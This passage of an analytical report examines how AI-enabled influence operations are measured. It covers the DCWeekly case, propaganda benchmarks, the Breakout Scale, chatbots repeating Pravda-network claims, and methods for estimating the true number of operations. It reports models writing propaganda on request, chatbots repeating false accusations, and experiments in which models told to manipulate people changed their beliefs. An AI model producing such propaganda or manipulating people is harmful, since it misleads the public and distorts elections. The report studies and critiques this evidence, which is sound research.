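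The rise in output is the clearest result. Production had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared the new rate with the busier period before that, which avoids exaggerating the increase. But they had no similar site without AI to compare it with, and they acknowledge that other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time. For example, the operators might have hired staff.

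The evidence on variety is weaker. Wack and colleagues describe 0.45 as almost twice 0.29, but it is only 55% higher. The figure also averages how mixed each article's subjects are, so it could rise even if the site as a whole covered the same subjects. The change of sources is better evidence. Copying a Fox News story would not have given the site the cynical tone about Ukraine that its operators wanted, but a model could add that tone while rewriting the story. Notes that the model left in the articles show that the operators had asked for this. The operators also had the model score stories for importance, probably to help choose which ones to run.

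Wack and colleagues then showed ten Ukraine articles from each period to 880 Americans. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

DCWeekly therefore published more than twice as many articles with no clear loss of quality, but this doesn't show that its influence doubled. Most of the articles were there to make the site look real so that it could lend credibility to an invented story about yachts, and the study does not measure how many people read them. Operations could also publish at high volume before AI. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Internet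 Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak in 2016, with a team of 400. DCWeekly averaged about 650 a week over the eight months, including the months when it only copied.

### What models could do

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or standard test, of AI models. Each week its software takes 50 new claims from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran. It prompts 17 models to write social media posts promoting each claim, using four differently worded requests, and another model judges the results. A model's integrity score is the share of answers in which it neither repeated the claim at full strength nor made it worse. These scores describe how models respond to test requests, but they are easy to mistake for evidence about real operations.

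Scores in July 2026 ran from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The three Ministral models added harmful details of their own in 62–67% of answers, and operators can run models like these privately. But a high score may reflect general caution, since Haiku complied with only 70% of requests to post harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96% of the harmless facts but only 18% of accurate statements critical of China, so it was filtering by political subject.

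Quelle and colleagues say they measure a model's propensity for use in a state campaign, not its effect on anyone's beliefs. Their "over 2,100 information operations" are claims, some from openly state-owned media, so adding that number to a count of covert operations would be a mistake.

The second test, from *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), simulates a social network in which language models play ordinary users, called civilians, and covert operators. The main experiments had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators, and a larger run had ten times as many of each. The researchers ran each simulation with and without the operators. They defined "directional lift" as how much further the civilians' average opinion moved towards the operators' goal when the operators were present.

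Simulated civilians' trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, while their trust in public institutions fell by 0.34. These results depend on rules the researchers wrote. A language model rates how persuasive a post is, and a formula converts that rating into a change of opinion, adjusting for factors such as trust in the source and how often the civilian has seen the post. The simulation also had one operator for every ten civilians, far more than any known campaign has achieved in a whole population. Olejnik and colleagues state that they do not estimate real-world persuasion, and present the system as a way to make assumptions explicit.

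Neither test shows that an operator used AI. Capable models are available to fraudsters, students and party activists, so their existence has a likelihood ratio of about 1 for any particular case. American officials told Drozdiak in October 2026 that they feared foreign actors would use AI to plan campaigns against the midterms, but it was not clear that anyone was doing so. If a database records such fears at all, it should record them as forecasts.

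### The Breakout Scale

Most reports that rate an operation's reach use the scale Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), before he joined OpenAI. He wanted a measure that investigators could apply on the day they discovered an operation, using evidence others could check, without knowing the operators' goals.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
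| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Beyond social media, through mainstream media |
| 5 | Through celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

OpenAI rated three of its February cases on the scale. In the third, "No Bell", a ChatGPT user probably in Russia wrote articles about African politics. Many appeared under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists.

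| Operation | What OpenAI observed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | 1.4 million subscribers to Rybar's main Telegram channel; no sign that mainstream media had repeated its content | Top of Category 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Mostly single-digit engagement on Facebook; some articles on Argentine news sites | Low Category 4 |
| No Bell | One Facebook Page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low Category 4 |

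Fish Food almost certainly reached more people than the other two, yet it has the lowest rating because the scale measures the kinds of barrier an operation has crossed, not how many people it reached. A Category 4 rating doesn't mean an operation is twice as large as a Category 2 one, and an average of ratings has no clear meaning.

An operation that calls for violence belongs in Category 6 even if nobody sees the call. The definitions also don't distinguish a response to an operation's message from a response to its exposure. Senator Tom Cotton asked for an investigation on the day OpenAI exposed the data-centre campaign. Counting that request as a policy response would move a failed campaign from the bottom of the scale to the top because OpenAI had reported it. Analysts should leave out responses to the exposure.

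The Breakout Scale is poorly suited to operations that don't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) uses the influence business that Anthropic reported as an example, because its accounts tried to build relationships and join communities rather than go viral. The paper proposes measuring individual conversations between people and AI, the integration of fake accounts into communities, and information built into the models. EU DisinfoLab compared the Breakout Scale with other frameworks, including an Impact-Risk Index, and found that they don't share a term for impact.

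The Chinese police operation also aimed to silence critics, which the scale misses because an operation can make someone stop posting with almost no reach. According to its own reports, fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) drew more than 300 shares or comments. But the operators also claimed to have provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing with them on X and then to have filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account by November 2025.

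### Inflated view counts and the Talarico video

Reports often cite view counts as evidence of reach, but operators can buy or fake views. Bloomberg investigated clips from Operation Overload, the Russian network also called Matryoshka. According to Meduza's summary of the findings, a clip could get up to 200,000 views in its first hour, but then the count stopped rising, and hardly anyone liked or reposted the clip.

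Real audiences find a popular post at different times, so its views grow quickly, slow down and continue to trickle in, and some viewers react. An analyst can see this pattern by recording the view count every hour, but not from the total alone. A low number of likes on its own is weaker evidence of fake views, because many people watch without reacting. Operators have reason to inflate their figures because they may use them to impress funders, as the Social Design Agency did with its comment totals.

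The video that falsely accused Talarico of sexual assault has two published view counts. The Council on Foreign Relations reports more than 850,000 views in the first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. By 23 October, three days after the video appeared, Meduza was citing an NBC News report that one post had more than 1.3 million views. Other accounts had spread the accusation, so the figures may be for different posts and don't show that views rose by 450,000. Adding them could count the same people twice.

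Neither source gives hourly counts or the number of views from real people, let alone from Texans. The early reposts by marketing bots are a reason for suspicion, but the larger political accounts that followed make it very likely that some viewers were real. A careful database entry would read "over 850,000 views on X in about 24 hours, share of real viewers unknown".

The video's claim could also reach people who never saw the video. In NewsGuard's tests almost a day after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. View counts leave out anyone who got the claim this way, and outsiders can't see how many people asked these tools about it.

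### Chatbots and the Pravda network

The chatbots probably repeated the accusation because there was little other information about it yet. Researchers call such a gap in reliable information a data void. The Council on Foreign Relations says it is unclear whether the Russian operators were targeting chatbots or just benefited from the void.

That question is also central to a dispute about the Pravda network, a mass publisher of pro-Kremlin articles also known as Portal Kombat. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They attributed this to "LLM grooming", or flooding the web with material so that large language models, the software behind chatbots, absorb it. Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh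 and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found that four chatbots supported such claims in only 5% of answers.

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims, presenting each claim in three ways, for a total of 450 answers. According to the AI Incident Database, the chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest. One style of prompt was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one imitated a "malign actor" who wanted propaganda. *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) describes an earlier NewsGuard test that used the same three styles and also found a failure rate of about a third. Because a third of the prompts were malign, chatbots that obeyed all of those and answered the others correctly would have scored 33%, even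 though users who weren't seeking propaganda would have seen no false claims.

Alyukov and colleagues wrote 13 prompts and put each to four chatbots, four times in Manchester and four in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned famous claims that news outlets had debunked, and five concerned details so obscure that only Pravda sites had covered them. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34, or 8%, cited a Pravda site. All 34 were replies to NewsGuard's prompts or the obscure ones.

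| Test | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network, some in the voice of a propagandist | Repeated the claim in 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, from famous claims to very obscure ones | Supported the claim in 5%; cited Pravda in 8% |
| CASM, July 2026 | 50 claims by a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin | Cited its falsehoods as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries |
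| FDD, March 2026 | International conflicts | Cited propaganda aligned with US adversaries most of the time |

All these results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Euronews (2026) reports that CASM, a British research group, deliberately used claims that its co-founder Carl Miller called "lurid" and outside mainstream discourse. Few reliable sources would have covered them, so the test was full of data voids. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) measured citations, and a chatbot can cite a propaganda site while explaining that it is wrong. The wording of questions also affects the results. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study, found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions and about a quarter of answers to malicious ones.

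Prompts don't explain the whole gap between 33% and 5%, however. Alyukov and colleagues used five of NewsGuard's prompts, which produced 160 of their answers. Even if all 21 failures had come from those prompts, the failure rate on them would have been 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other factors, such as the choice of chatbots, the date of testing or how researchers classified the answers. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting some answers as repetition when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. They also complain that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, so outsiders can't settle the point by repeating the test.

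The lower figure is probably the better guide for ordinary users, since few of them ask detailed questions about false stories like the one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Even 5% may be too high, because every prompt was about a false claim. The test was also small, dates from April 2025, and covered only English prompts.

Alyukov and colleagues are less convincing when they treat data voids as an alternative to grooming. They argue that successful grooming would make Pravda citations appear in answers to all kinds of question. But a propagandist flooding the web would succeed first on subjects nobody else had written about, so citations confined to obscure subjects fit both explanations. Their better argument is that Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin content whether or not Western media have covered the subject, so they don't seem to be seeking out voids. Lawfare attributes some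 chatbot errors to accidental exposure and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials in January 2025 that their narratives could "change worldwide AI", which is evidence of intent but not of success.

NewsGuard's August 2025 test of false claims in the news generally also weakens the case for a special Pravda effect. Chatbots repeated those claims more than a third of the time. If chatbots repeat falsehoods that Pravda never promoted about as often as those it did, its millions of articles may have added little.

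### Whether anyone changed their mind

Reach is a step towards influence, but SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that researchers can demonstrate an effect only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done otherwise. The best-known attempt to do this for a real operation is a 2023 *Nature Communications* article on the Internet Research Agency. Gregory Eady and colleagues linked the survey answers of about 1,500 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds during the 2016 campaign. They found that exposure was heavily concentrated among 1% of users and had no detectable effect. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans. The study covered only Twitter and could have missed very small effects.

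Experiments with AI-written propaganda have produced much larger numbers. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took the main claims of real covert propaganda articles and had GPT-3 write articles on the same subjects. About 24% of Americans who had not read an article agreed with the claims, compared with about 47% of those who read an original and 44% of those who read a GPT-3 version. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the researchers used three AI articles for each subject so that one unusually good or bad text would not decide the result, and discarded those that differed greatly in length from the human articles.

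Newer experiments have tested persuasion in conversation, and Quelle and colleagues summarise several. In one from 2025, GPT-4 out-argued human debaters when it had basic demographic facts about its opponent. Another 2025 experiment found that special training and prompting could make models over 50% more persuasive across hundreds of political issues. Research from 2026 found that models told to manipulate people could change people's beliefs and behaviour.

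These experiments do not contradict the Twitter study. Participants agree to read the whole article or talk to the chatbot, and researchers usually question them immediately afterwards. Someone scrolling through X may not finish reading a post, and will see many other political posts the same day. The experiments are good evidence that AI can write propaganda about as well as people can, and that a chatbot can persuade someone who is willing to talk to it. They would apply most directly to operations that hold long private conversations, which are also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

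The election result could not show whether the Talarico video had worked, because nobody can observe the same election without the video. One newsletter nevertheless told readers in its election-day headline that they would find out that night. The view count is also consistent with very different effects, as a rough calculation with invented percentages shows. If a tenth of the 850,000 views came from Texas voters, one each, and 0.5% of those voters changed their vote, the video shifted 425 votes. If every view came from a different Texas voter and 5% changed their vote, it shifted 42,500. In an election with eight million voters, 425 votes would matter only in a near tie, while 42,500 could decide a close race.

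## Estimating the true number from the known cases

Several organisations keep running totals that people cite to show how common AI-enabled influence operations are. The totals range from 78 to more than 19,000, but none of them is a count of AI-enabled influence operations. An analyst can estimate how many real cases a list has missed and how many false ones it contains, but first has to work out what is being counted.

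### What the existing lists count

The largest total comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects data and advises governments. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, each entry is a cluster of news articles about one event. Language models sort the clusters into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The monitor covers every kind of harm, and a hazard may involve no harm. The newest entry at the time concerned warnings that advanced AI could cause a global collapse in asset prices.

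The OECD's *AI-Generated Disinformation Threatens Democracies, Study Finds* (2026), an April entry in its AI incident monitor, is a news story about research. The monitor classed it as an incident because the research described harm that had already happened, so a study of old cases added a new incident to the total. The monitor also gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. The OECD's description of the method puts the average number of new entries at around 10 a day in one passage and 30 in another.

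Human editors choose the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, of which 25 concerned politics or influence operations. Fourteen of those 25 are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press to find more. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

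The database's entries also differ in how much they cover. According to the AI Incident Database's *Information manipulation actors*, one entry covers at least 129 deepfakes that circulated before South Korea's 2024 parliamentary election. Another covers both of the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. Two of the 25 recent political entries describe chatbots that misidentified genuine images during the Iran war, rather than an operation of any kind.

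Lists of deepfakes count pieces of media, many of which have nothing to do with covert campaigns. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) introduced the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which also includes "cheapfakes", made with ordinary editing. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examined every use of AI that WIRED recorded in the 2024 elections. It found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. One Californian candidate, for example, lost his voice to laryngitis and openly used a clone of it. Four more cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive political cases, before excluding a video of a hired actor that WIRED wrongly listed as AI-generated.

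Not even all of those 35 are influence operations as this report defines them, because some people post deceptive images under their own names. The essay discusses AI-generated pictures of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts, which Donald Trump shared himself.

Princeton's dataset of influence efforts comes closest to counting operations, although most of its cases began before generative AI was widely available. *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset* (2023) defines an effort as a coordinated campaign by a state, or by the ruling party in an autocracy, using content designed to look native to the target country. This definition excludes lone individuals, firms working for private clients and ruling parties in democracies. The paper identifies 78 foreign and 25 domestic efforts between 2011 and early 2021, based on more than 1,000 media reports and 500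 research publications.

The inclusion rule has a large effect on Princeton's total. An early version, *Trends in Online Foreign Influence Efforts* (Alizadeh, Martin and Shapiro, 2019), counted 53 efforts that were foreign, deceptive and clearly political. It left out at least 41 others that met only some of these criteria, so a looser rule would have given at least 94. *Trends in Online Influence Efforts Version 2* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) reported 76 foreign efforts over a period that began a year earlier. By September 2024 the total was 107 (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2024).

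| List | What one entry is | What qualifies | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEAS reports | An incident | Foreign manipulation that its analysts observed | 540 in 2025, of which 147 involved AI |
| Atherton, AI Incident Database | An event, or a group of similar events | Reported harm involving AI | 148 added in three months, 25 of them political |
| OECD monitor | A cluster of news articles | Harm from AI, or a plausible risk of it | About 19,533 |
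| Walker and colleagues, Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | A piece of fake media | Political relevance, with or without AI | Over 1,000 English-language posts since January 2025 |
| Princeton dataset | A campaign, lasting 2.2 years on average in the 2019 version | A state sponsor, a political aim and a false local identity | 107 foreign efforts since 2011 |
| Knight First Amendment Institute, using WIRED's list | A use of AI | Any link to an election in 2024 | 78 |

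The figure for the deepfakes database comes from Schonauer (2026), in *In Focus*, who cites the Guardian.

### Why the lists cannot be added or ranked

Adding the totals would count many events more than once. The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 are in the AI Incident Database, and any news coverage of them could also have entered the OECD's monitor. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tracker that uses language models to reclassify reports from the AI Incident Database, so the tracker is not an independent source.

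Ranking the totals makes no sense either. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes connected with the 2024 elections worldwide, against WIRED's 78, but it began collecting in September 2023. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues collected 231 around the American election alone, between May and December. Their total is higher than both worldwide totals because they counted individual images, videos and audio clips on social media, while the worldwide lists relied on cases that somebody had already written about.

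Rankings within a single list can also mislead. The EEAS lists the 15 countries that foreign manipulation targeted most often in 2025, starting with Ukraine (112 incidents), France (107) and Moldova (94). The 15 counts add up to 599, more than the 540 incidents in the report, because one incident can target several countries. Dividing Ukraine's 112 by 599 would therefore understate the share of incidents that targeted it.

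A total can also change its meaning when someone repeats it. *Russia and China stepping up hybrid pressure on the EU's information space*, from the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, reports 540 incidents involving AI in 2025, up from 180 the year before. The EEAS recorded 147, up from 41, so the Ukrainian figure for 2025 is almost four times too high.

The lists differ even on whether the problem is growing. Jacob Shapiro, who helped build the Princeton dataset, dates the peak in influence efforts to 2018 and says that only China and Russia still launch new ones, according to a summary of his talk in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025). The EEAS says attacks are becoming more frequent and more intense. Both accounts could be accurate, because Princeton counts campaigns while the EEAS counts incidents, and an old campaign can produce more incidents every year.

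The trend can also reverse within one organisation's figures, depending on what is counted. The EEAS recorded 7% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of channels (websites and social media accounts) involved fell by 72%. EUvsDisinfo reports that the 505 incidents in the 2024 sample involved some 38,000 channels, while the EEAS found only 10,500 for 2025.

Several lists depend on news coverage, so they grow when journalists pay more attention to AI. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation of the OECD's data, reports that incidents have risen in number but remained a stable proportion of all AI-related events in the news. Commercial figures have a similar weakness. Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers* reports that IdentifAI, a startup that detects deepfakes, found four incidents in January 2020 and 3,165 in March 2026,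 nearly a third of the 10,000 in its report. The increase may reflect more deepfakes or a much more intensive search by the company.

In *IGP releases new dataset*, Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics said researchers lacked a unified view of foreign operations against elections, and it released another dataset to provide one.

### How detection changes the count

Combining attribution, publication and coding into one publication rate shortens the earlier formula for how many operations reach a database:

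published count = true number × detection rate × publication rate

All the figures below are invented.

| Year | True number | Detection rate | Publication rate | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40% | 75% | 30 |
| Second | 100 | 60% | 75% | 45 |
| Third | 160 | 30% | 50% | 24 |

In the second year the number of operations stays the same, but the count rises by half because investigators have improved. In the third year there are 60% more operations than before, but the count falls to its lowest level because fewer people are looking and those who find something are more reluctant to publish it. Anyone who read only the last column would be wrong about the trend in both years.

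The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a report lists 30 operations, and experts think the detection rate is between 20% and 60% and the publication rate between 50% and 90%. The true number could then be as low as 56 (30 ÷ 0.6 ÷ 0.9) or as high as 300 (30 ÷ 0.2 ÷ 0.5). Most of that uncertainty comes from the detection rate. A company can calculate its publication rate exactly, since it knows how many operations it banned and how many it described.

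The same reasoning can test a claim about growth. The EEAS says that AI cases rose by about 259% in a year, from 41 in 2024 to 147, or from 8% of its incidents to 27%. Some of the increase could come from analysts getting better at recognising AI. If all of it did, the true share must have been at least 27% in both years, and analysts must have missed at least 70% of the AI use in their 2024 incidents.

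Analysts could have missed that much AI-written text, which often leaves no trace, but they are less likely to have missed that much audio and video. The EEAS says that in 2025 operators moved from generic AI voiceovers to cloning particular people's voices, a change analysts can hear. At least part of the growth is therefore probably real. However, 259% is the growth in cases where analysts identified AI, and AI use may have grown much less.

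### Capture-recapture

Ecologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and see what share has marks. If 40% are marked, they infer that they marked about 40% of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and researchers can apply it to any two lists of the same kind of thing.

Suppose a social platform publishes a list of 40 operations and a university team publishes a list of 30, for the same year and the same country. Twelve operations are on both lists. The platform's list includes 12 of the team's 30, or 40%, so it probably includes about 40% of all operations. If 40 operations are 40% of the total, the total is 100:

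estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different operations between them (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated total of 100 means about 42 are on neither list. Even if the two searches were independent, chance makes this estimate rough, and a standard formula for the margin of error gives a range of roughly 65 to 130 for the total.

The bigger difficulty is that the searches are rarely independent. Suppose the university team found six of the 12 shared operations only because the platform told it about them. Without those tips, the team would have listed 24 operations, six of them also on the platform's list, and the estimate would have been 40 × 24 ÷ 6 = 160. Shared leads make the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Meta, for example, found the International Burke Institute's accounts after OpenAI had shared what it knew.

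Different blind spots have the opposite effect. Suppose there are 100 operations, of which 50 post on the platform's own service and 50 mostly post elsewhere. The platform finds 30 of the first group and 10 of the second, while the university team finds 5 of the first and 25 of the second. If the searches are independent within each group, both teams should find 3 of the same operations in the first group (30 × 5 ÷ 50) and 5 in the second (10 × 25 ÷ 50).

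| Situation | Platform's list | University's list | On both | Estimate | True number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| The platform passes on six leads | 40 | 30 | 12 | 100 | 160 |
| Each searches mainly where the other doesn't | 40 | 30 | 8 | 150 | 100 |

An analyst who had only the two lists could not tell the first two situations apart. To correct for shared leads, the analyst would need to know how each case on the university's list began.

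Operations that neither organisation could ever have found are a harder problem. If both organisations depend on operators making mistakes, the estimate of 100 covers only careless operators. There might be another 20 careful ones, or another 500. Capture-recapture is therefore least informative about the careful operators, who worry alarmed observers most.

Matching errors can also change the estimate considerably, because the formula divides by the overlap, which is a small number. Analysts often give the same operation different names. If they failed to recognise two of the 12 shared cases, the overlap would fall to ten and the estimate would rise to 120. Mistaken cases also raise the estimate, because two organisations are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so the mistakes usually lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If eight of the platform's 40 operations were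 really groups of genuine activists, and none was on the university's list, the correct estimate would be 32 × 30 ÷ 12, or 80.

The existing trackers are poorly suited to this method. The MIT tracker is the least suitable because it takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. TechRound (2026) reports that the database logged 346 cases in 2025. If all 346 were also in the MIT tracker, the formula would give 346 × 346 ÷ 346 = 346, as if no incident had been missed. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database overlap less, but both depend on the press, so an event that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both.

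A third list can help because an analyst can then check whether two of the lists overlap more than expected. Even with three lists, the analyst can't detect operations that all of them were bound to miss.

### Correcting for false positives

When investigators count accounts rather than operations, they usually rely on software that flags suspicious ones. The share of accounts flagged can differ from the share that are fake because the software misses some fake accounts and flags some genuine ones.

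Correcting it requires two facts about the software. Its sensitivity is the share of fake accounts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine accounts that it correctly leaves alone. The true share is then:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the software has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and it flags 2% of accounts. The estimated true share is (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.01 ÷ 0.79, which is about 1.3%. If the specificity were 98%, the numerator would be zero, so the estimated share would be zero.

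| Specificity | True share of fake accounts | Share of flagged accounts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | None |
| 99.5% | 1.9% | 25% |
| 99% | 1.3% | 49% |
| 98% | 0% | All |

On a platform with ten million accounts, lowering the specificity from 99% to 98% reduces the estimate from about 127,000 fake accounts to zero. Below 98%, the formula gives a negative number, which means that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

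Few people know whether their software has a specificity of 98% or 99%. To find out, they would have to run it on accounts they know are genuine. If it wrongly flags ten out of 1,000 such accounts, the best estimate of its specificity is 99%, but because of chance the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%. The true share of fake accounts could then be between 0.2% and 1.8%.

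The choice of test accounts can introduce a larger error. Software that looks for frequent, repetitive political posting will rarely flag someone who posts holiday photographs, so a test on ordinary users would make it look very accurate. It could be much less accurate on committed activists, who are the people most likely to take part in the discussions that investigators examine.

A high flagged share is less fragile, but it can still be badly wrong. A British politician cited figures from Cyabra, which judged 26% of accounts in the discussion of Scottish independence inauthentic. Quoting 26% as the true share assumes that Cyabra almost never mistakes real accounts for fake ones. If its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 90%, the true share would be about 23%. At the same sensitivity, the true share would be 10% with a specificity of 80%, and about 2% with a specificity of 75%.

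### Putting bounds on disputed cases

Suppose an analyst wants to know what share of the 58 operations in the capture-recapture example have a foreign state behind them. The evidence firmly ties 20 to a foreign state and firmly rules out foreign state involvement in 23. Whether a foreign state was behind the other 15 is disputed.

An analyst can put bounds on the share of known cases backed by a foreign state without settling the 15 disputed ones. If none of the 15 had a foreign state behind it, the share would be 20 out of 58, or 34%. If all of them did, it would be 35 out of 58, or 60%. As long as the 43 firm judgements are right, the true share of the known cases lies between these bounds, and people who disagree about every disputed case can still accept that range.

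A common shortcut is to drop the disputed cases, which gives 20 out of 43, or 47%. This looks more precise, but it is correct only if foreign states are behind the same proportion of disputed cases as of settled ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random".

The disputed cases are unlikely to resemble the settled ones. A government that wants to conceal its role may hire a contractor abroad, so cases with a foreign sponsor could be unusually hard to settle, which would make 47% too low. But politicians also allege foreign backing for domestic critics on little evidence, and these cases stay disputed because there is no foreign sponsor to find. If there are many of them, 47% is too high. The analyst can't know which effect is larger without investigating the disputed cases.

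For example, in its data for 2025, the EEAS attributed 29% of incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed. Someone who dropped the unattributed incidents would conclude that Russia was responsible for 83% (29 ÷ 35). Depending on who was behind the unattributed incidents, Russia's share could be anywhere from 29% to 94%, and China's from 6% to 71%. These figures alone therefore don't establish that Russia was responsible for more incidents than China.

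Few people who follow the subject would believe that China was really ahead. They may well be right, but they would need evidence about the unattributed incidents to support that view. The EEAS has some, since it found signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese infrastructure. If it published how many of those incidents showed signs of each country's involvement, readers could narrow the bounds.

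Analysts can narrow the bounds by making an assumption, as long as they state it. If they assume that a foreign state is behind five to ten of the 15 disputed cases, the share lies between 43% and 52%. Anyone who rejects the assumption can use the wider range.

The bounds are much wider for all operations than for the known ones. If the capture-recapture estimate of 100 operations is right, 42 have not been found, and their sponsors are unknown. Foreign states could be behind as few as 20% of all operations (20 of 100) or as many as 77% (20 + 15 + 42). Published breakdowns by country rarely include a warning about this uncertainty.

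### Sampling posts at random

Researchers can avoid relying on lists of known cases by drawing a random sample of posts and checking each one, much as pollsters estimate public opinion without asking everyone. The main advantage is that a post can enter the sample even if no journalist or investigator has noticed it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) shows how uncertain such estimates are. It covers six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in March and April 2025. Only LinkedIn supplied random samples, so the researchers built much of the collection by searching for about 100 keywords in each language, on subjects such as the war in Ukraine, migration and health. From the results they drew 500 posts per platform in each country, giving posts with more views a higher chance of selection. Fact-checkers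 labelled the posts, and about 11,800 remained after the researchers removed those no longer online.

They first calculated the ordinary margin of error, which reflects only random sampling. Then they allowed for mistakes by the junior fact-checkers, whose work senior colleagues had partly rechecked, and for the choice of keywords. To measure the effect of the keywords, they repeatedly drew new sets at random from their list, with some words repeated and others left out, and recalculated the result for each set.

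| Language | Share of posts that were false or misleading | Margin from sampling alone | Margin from all three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 17.5% | 15.9–19.3% | 16.7–23.1% |
| Slovak | 7.6% | 6.5–8.8% | 5.5–16.3% |
| Polish | 6.0% | 5.0–7.2% | 4.0–9.2% |
| Spanish | 5.0% | 4.0–6.2% | 3.2–7.2% |

The choice of keywords caused most of the extra uncertainty. For Slovak, it widened the range to 4.5–16.7% even before the researchers allowed for labelling mistakes. Correcting for those mistakes shifted the estimates, raising the French figure from 17.5% to 19.7%, but widened the ranges very little.

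The real uncertainty is probably larger still. Resampling the keywords can't show what fact-checkers would have found with words they never thought of. The researchers had keyword records only for TikTok, X and YouTube, so they couldn't resample Facebook's keywords. Facebook's range hardly widens for that reason, not because its sample was shown to be better.

The percentages also don't represent everything people see, because about half the keywords were ambiguous or associated with misinformation, which would tend to bring in more false posts. The 17.5% for French is a share of the posts that fact-checkers judged false, credible or unverifiable. As a share of all the posts they labelled, including irrelevant and abusive ones, it is 10.9%. On the same basis, the Spanish figure falls from 5.0% to 2.4%.

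These are estimates of misleading posts, not of influence operations. Amarasinghe and colleagues did not try to judge intent, because content alone rarely reveals it. Their figures include a sincere user who repeats a false rumour about vaccines, but not a Russian account that shares a genuine Reuters article. They also leave out "Ani", the invented Berliner, if she only gives her opinion on Armenian politics. Using AI to produce a post does not affect its label either, since fact-checkers judged only whether the post was misleading.

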